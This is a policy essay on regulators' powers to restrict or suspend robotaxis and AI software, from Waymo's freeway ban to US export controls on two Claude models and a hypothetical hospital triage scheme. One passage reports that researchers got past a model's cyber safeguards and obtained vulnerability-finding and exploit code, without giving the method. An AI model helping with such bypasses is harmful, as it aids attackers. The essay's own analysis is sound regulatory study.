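The DMV also acted before anyone was hurt. Under the old rules, its only formal option would have been to suspend a service that was already making more than a million passenger trips a month in California in 2025. It might well have asked for another voluntary cut instead. Waymo's case suggests that regulators will use a milder power if they have one, though one case can't show how often.

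A restriction works only if someone can tell when it applies. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to recognize construction zones, so ordering them to avoid those zones would have been of little use. The DMV had to ban them from freeways, a larger category that the cars could identify reliably. A health regulator would face the same difficulty with a diagnostic model that missed one kind of tumor. It could forbid a hospital to use the model on an age group or type of scan in which the tumor is common, but not specifically on patients with the tumor, because nobody knows in advance who they are.

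We can learn less from the Waymo case about whether companies will report their failures. The DMV's stated reasons for restricting Waymo concern only how the cars drove, while half of its grounds against Cruise concerned disclosure. Waymo also had little chance to hide its incidents, because they happened in front of road crews, police officers and people with cameras. Cruise's crash seriously injured someone, which could by itself explain the heavier sanction. These differences make it hard to conclude from the two cases that a company will keep most of its business if its failures are out in the open.

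### The cost of stopping a service that is safer than people

Stopping a robotaxi service puts some of its passengers back in cars with human drivers. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026). If that estimate is right, suspending the whole service could injure more people than the fault that prompted it.

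Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have 18. If a suspension moved 60 percent of those miles to human drivers, and the other passengers took the train or stayed at home, there would be about 60 crashes, 42 more than if Waymo had kept driving. The suspension would reduce crashes only if human drivers took over less than 18 percent of the miles, not counting injuries on trains.

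The estimate is weaker evidence about freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles only in November 2025 and stopped them for about two months the following summer, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. An average is also a poor guide to rare but potentially very severe events, such as a car driving at speed into a road crew. None of the 11 autumn incidents led to a collision, but that record is compatible with a collision risk as high as 24 percent each time a car enters a closed lane.

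A company could also defend almost any fault by arguing that its cars were still safer on average than human drivers, as long as the fault was too rare to change that average, and that the regulator should therefore leave them alone. But the regulator's practical choice is often between the service with the fault and the same service without the dangerous part. The freeway ban looks good on that comparison because it kept most of the safety benefit that Waymo claims.

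The ban also creates small risks. A trip that avoids the freeway takes longer and passes more intersections and pedestrians, and some passengers will call a human driver who can take the freeway. If the ban lasted for years, these risks could add up to more than the risk it removed. The DMV could check by comparing injury crashes per trip, and the number of trips, before and after November 11. It now gets crash and mileage reports from every permit holder, but it would need data from ride-hailing companies to find out how many passengers switched to human drivers.

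### Britain and Texas

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a wider range of sanctions than California's rules. It covers both the company responsible for how the vehicle drives itself and the operator, which needs a license to run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. These roles are close to those of developer and deployer.

The British government can vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorization. It can also order a company to take specific steps, fine it, or require it to make amends to people it has affected. Withholding safety information or giving false information is a crime, with heavier sentences if someone dies or is seriously injured. This amounts to the separate penalty for concealment that the formal models support, and Cruise's briefings would have been an obvious test of it. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them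 without assigning blame, similar to NASA's reporting system for aviation. But the government planned to bring the full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how it will use these powers.

Texas requires much less of companies than California does before they start operating. For years it let them run driverless cars without a state permit. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, requires commercial operators to get an authorization, but they obtain it largely by certifying that their cars can obey traffic laws, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails. They don't have to complete a set number of test miles or submit a safety case. Texas can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the cars endanger the public, so its most severe sanctions resemble California's. It is stricter than California in one respect, since it treats the company as the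 driver under traffic law and police can write it an ordinary ticket.

Because its entry rules are lighter, Texas has less information about a car's weaknesses before something goes wrong. In November, Waymo took its cars off Austin's freeways because of incidents in California and an order that didn't bind it in Texas. A less cautious company could have kept driving on them until Texas had incidents of its own.

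## Stopping AI software without an operating license

California could restrict Waymo because the company needed a state permit to run its cars. Most AI software needs no such permit, so governments that want to stop it have to use laws on privacy, consumer protection, online content or exports. Some of these laws let a government act within hours, but they differ widely in how a company can get its software back into service.

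| | ChatGPT in Italy | Rite Aid | Grok in Southeast Asia | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2023 | December 2023 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| Legal ground | EU data protection law | Consumer protection law and an earlier order | Rules on online content | Export controls |
| What stopped | The service for users in one country | One retailer's facial recognition | The service in three countries | Both models, worldwide |
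| Length | About four weeks | Five years | About two weeks in Malaysia, three in Indonesia | 18 days |
| Way back | A published list of changes | The ban expires | Assurances from the company | No published criteria |

### ChatGPT and Grok

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach exposed users' conversations and payment details, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Its president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the authority ratified it on April 8 (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023)). The Garante was also worried about false information about real people and the lack of an age check on a service meant for users over 13 (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024)).

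The order relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. ChatGPT couldn't serve Italians without processing their data, so OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and that the company had 20 days to explain how it was complying.

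In April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made a list of changes by April 30. The changes in Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) include clearer information, a legal basis for using people's data, and rights for both users and non-users. OpenAI restored the service on April 28. The published list and the deadline probably helped, because the company knew exactly what it had to do to restore the service. But the Garante could check a privacy notice much more easily than ChatGPT's accuracy, and no developer knew how to eliminate false answers in a month. The Garante did not issue its final decision until November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order.

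Malaysia's communications regulator went from warnings to blocking Grok in eight days, a small example of an enforcement pyramid. People were using the chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of real women and minors. The regulator sent notices on January 3 and 8, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026). X, the social network that hosts Grok, replied that users could report bad images. The regulator thought this did too little about risks in the tool's design, according to SoyaCincau's *MCMC* (2026), and it blocked Grok on January 11.

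Indonesia had blocked Grok a day before Malaysia did, under a 2020 regulation that requires online providers to keep prohibited content off their systems. The two countries were the first to block it (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines followed on January 15, then announced within a week that it would lift the block because xAI had promised changes (Newswav, *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes*).

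Malaysia lifted its block after X supplied clarifications and "initial confirmations" that safeguards were in place, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. Indonesia accepted a written commitment and warned that it could suspend Grok again (Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*). A company's assurance is weaker evidence than a test, and California demanded evidence from Waymo after its first repair failed. The blocks seem to have pushed xAI to promise changes quickly, but several governments were pressing the company at once, so the promises can't be attributed to any single block.

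### A ban on one deployer

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is the only deployer among these cases. Between 2012 and 2020 it used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and employees followed and sometimes humiliated people the system had misidentified, according to the federal complaint described in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*. The false matches particularly affected women and people of color (FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023)).

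The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this harm. It also alleged that the company had broken a 2010 order by failing to oversee its technology suppliers (Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*). Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance (Murphy's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*).

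The ban's scope was sensible because the pharmacies could stay open and keep filling prescriptions, but it came too late. The alleged use had ended three years earlier, so the ban could only keep Rite Aid from starting again and perhaps warn other retailers. Like John Barchi's suspension, it will expire whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. The settlement bound only Rite Aid, so its suppliers could still sell the same system to another chain.

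### Export controls on two Claude models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

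The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, removing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government may have known of other dangers.

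Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He also said such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications. Skipping that review sped up the order but removed a chance for another department to question the evidence.

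The order's legal basis was weak in at least two ways. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce this power, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked it.

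Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the suspension was nearly over before a court could reasonably have ruled, much as in Barchi's case.

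On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department what would lead it to restore access, whether it had tested comparable models, and whether it had first offered Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). On June 26, the department let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

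By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for testing, and staff for joint research. Some of this work was already under way. Because Commerce had published no conditions for lifting the order, outsiders can't tell which of the promises it required.

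### Unpublished criteria

OpenAI seems to have taken the Anthropic order as a warning. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch in July. The executive order of June 2 had disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government created one anyway. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches a similar conclusion.

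In August, the administration reportedly finished a framework for releasing advanced models but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, observed that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company can't deliberately stay within limits it has never seen. Its safest course is to ask permission for everything, which gives officials more power than a published license would.

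The government was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of Claude when it sent the June letter. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order was retaliation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued it. Both readings fit the public facts. A published threshold and test results for rival models would at least have let people check whether the government treated similar models alike.

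The Center also imagines an administration granting one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but secret criteria would make it hard to detect. Officials have a good reason to keep a working bypass secret, since publishing it would help attackers, but they could still publish the standard a model has to meet and show the evidence to a judge in private. The FRONTIER Act would partly address the secrecy by requiring an emergency order to state the criteria for lifting it.

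### What European authorities can stop

The EU AI Act gives authorities explicit powers to stop AI systems. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must give the responsible company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still endanger people. For general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

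These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, but only some of the rules behind them are certain to be in force. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The Commission proposed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, which include emergency triage systems. Until those duties apply, an authority would have few AI Act rules to enforce against a hospital's triage model and would probably need to use data protection or medical device law instead.

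### How software differs from a robotaxi fleet

Unlike Cruise, many companies that deploy AI software can't repair it. A license could have kept Rite Aid from misusing facial recognition, but the supplier's other customers would still have had the same faulty system. Acting against the developer, however, also affects people whose use is low-risk. Anthropic described Fable as a model for hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost it, including those who only used it for tasks like editing letters. A regulator therefore needs power over both deployers and developers, and has to work out where the fault lies before choosing which to act against.

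Robotaxi passengers can take a taxi if the service is suspended, but customers of AI software may not even know that they depend on a particular model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to search their internal tools and customer systems for hidden connections to the two models. Anthropic's other models were still available, but the firm warned that companies might need to test a substitute, or check it against their industry's rules, before switching.

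Many users can also switch to a downloadable model, which its developer no longer controls, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch easily among hundreds of models. In the last week of June, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens there (the small chunks of text used to measure AI usage), 78 percent more than American models and over twice as many as at the end of May. By mid-July, Chinese models that anyone can download held the top five places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

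The suspension was probably only part of the reason. Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, some cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest model, and a strong new one came out in mid-June. OpenRouter's users are also unusually free to switch models, and a hospital would take longer. Still, a suspension could increase the danger it was meant to reduce if it sends users to a model with weaker safeguards.

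Updates can change which model answers a request. When Fable's new classifier blocks a request, an older model responds instead. A hospital that had tested only Fable would then rely on a model it had not tested. The classifier looks for cybersecurity requests, so it would rarely affect a hospital, but a developer could route medical questions in the same way. Greenberg Traurig also mentions customers whose systems adopt the newest model automatically. If a license names a version, an automatic update could put these customers in breach of its terms.

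### An illustration: AI triage in a hospital network

The hospital network, numbers and regulatory thresholds in this example are hypothetical. The network's emergency departments use one vendor's model to sort 12,500 patients a week by urgency, and nurses can overrule it. The model rates 5,000 of these patients as non-urgent. A patient rated non-urgent who needs intensive care within a day counts as a missed emergency under the license, which allows 2 per 1,000 non-urgent ratings, or 10 a week.

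| Step | Trigger | Evidence | Route back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 18 or more missed emergencies in a week, or missing logs | Weekly counts checked against intensive care records | An explanation within five days, and four weeks without another alarm |
| Human review of every rating | A second alarm within those four weeks, or no credible explanation | Independent doctors' review of the missed cases | A repaired model passes a test on old cases, then runs under review for eight weeks without an alarm |
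| Limits on patient groups | Errors concentrate in a group that staff can recognize on arrival | Error rates by group, or tests on that group's old records | The repaired model passes a test on that group, then handles it under review |
| Suspension with a fallback | Errors continue despite the earlier steps, a fault is immediately dangerous, or the network hid a fault | Continued alarms, a failed safety test, or records that contradict the network's reports | Proof of repair, then return one department at a time |
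| Revocation | The network defies a suspension, falsifies records or repeatedly fails to supervise the system | Findings that the network can contest at a hearing | A new application after two years, with different managers in charge |

The alarm threshold has to allow for chance. If missed emergencies occur independently, a network that exactly meets the standard would have 18 or more in about one week out of 70. If its rate doubled, the alarm would go off in the first week about 70 percent of the time, and the chance of four weeks without an alarm would be less than 1 percent. Four weeks without an alarm are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is no longer that high.

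Weekly counts work badly for small groups. If pregnant women make up 2 percent of the non-urgent ratings, it would take 50 weeks to see as many expected cases among them as the whole network has in one. The regulator would have to test the model on pregnant women's old records instead of waiting for new cases.

Reviewing every rating at two minutes each would take about 417 hours a week, or the work of 11 full-time nurses. That cost gives the network a strong reason to press its vendor for a repair. Tired nurses may start approving whatever rating the model gives, so the regulator should give them old cases with wrong ratings and measure how many they catch.

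Before suspending the model, the regulator should compare it with what would replace it. Suppose nurses working alone miss 3 emergencies per 1,000 non-urgent ratings. Suspending a model that misses 4 would prevent about 5 missed emergencies a week, but suspending one that misses 2.5 would add two or three, even though that model breaks the license's standard. In the second case, the regulator should keep the model running under review or limit it to the patients it handles well. The license should require the network to measure its nurses' performance before installing the model, because the regulator can't make this comparison otherwise.

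Staff also need to practice the fallback. Each department could sort patients by hand for one shift a week, so that nurses keep the skill and managers learn how many staff they would need. If the network would rather fall back on another AI model, it should test that model in advance.

If the fault came from a vendor's update, the regulator should warn everyone using that version and refer the vendor to an authority that can order a correction or a recall. Meanwhile, the network could return to the previous version if its contract requires the vendor to keep that version available. For later updates, the license could require the network to run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, while staff act only on the old version's ratings.

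A network that promptly reported a fault and started reviewing every rating on its own could avoid a recorded violation, while one that altered its logs would go straight to suspension. Revocation would punish the network's conduct more than the model's errors, since the network could replace a bad model. The hospitals would stay open after a revocation, and nurses would do the triage.
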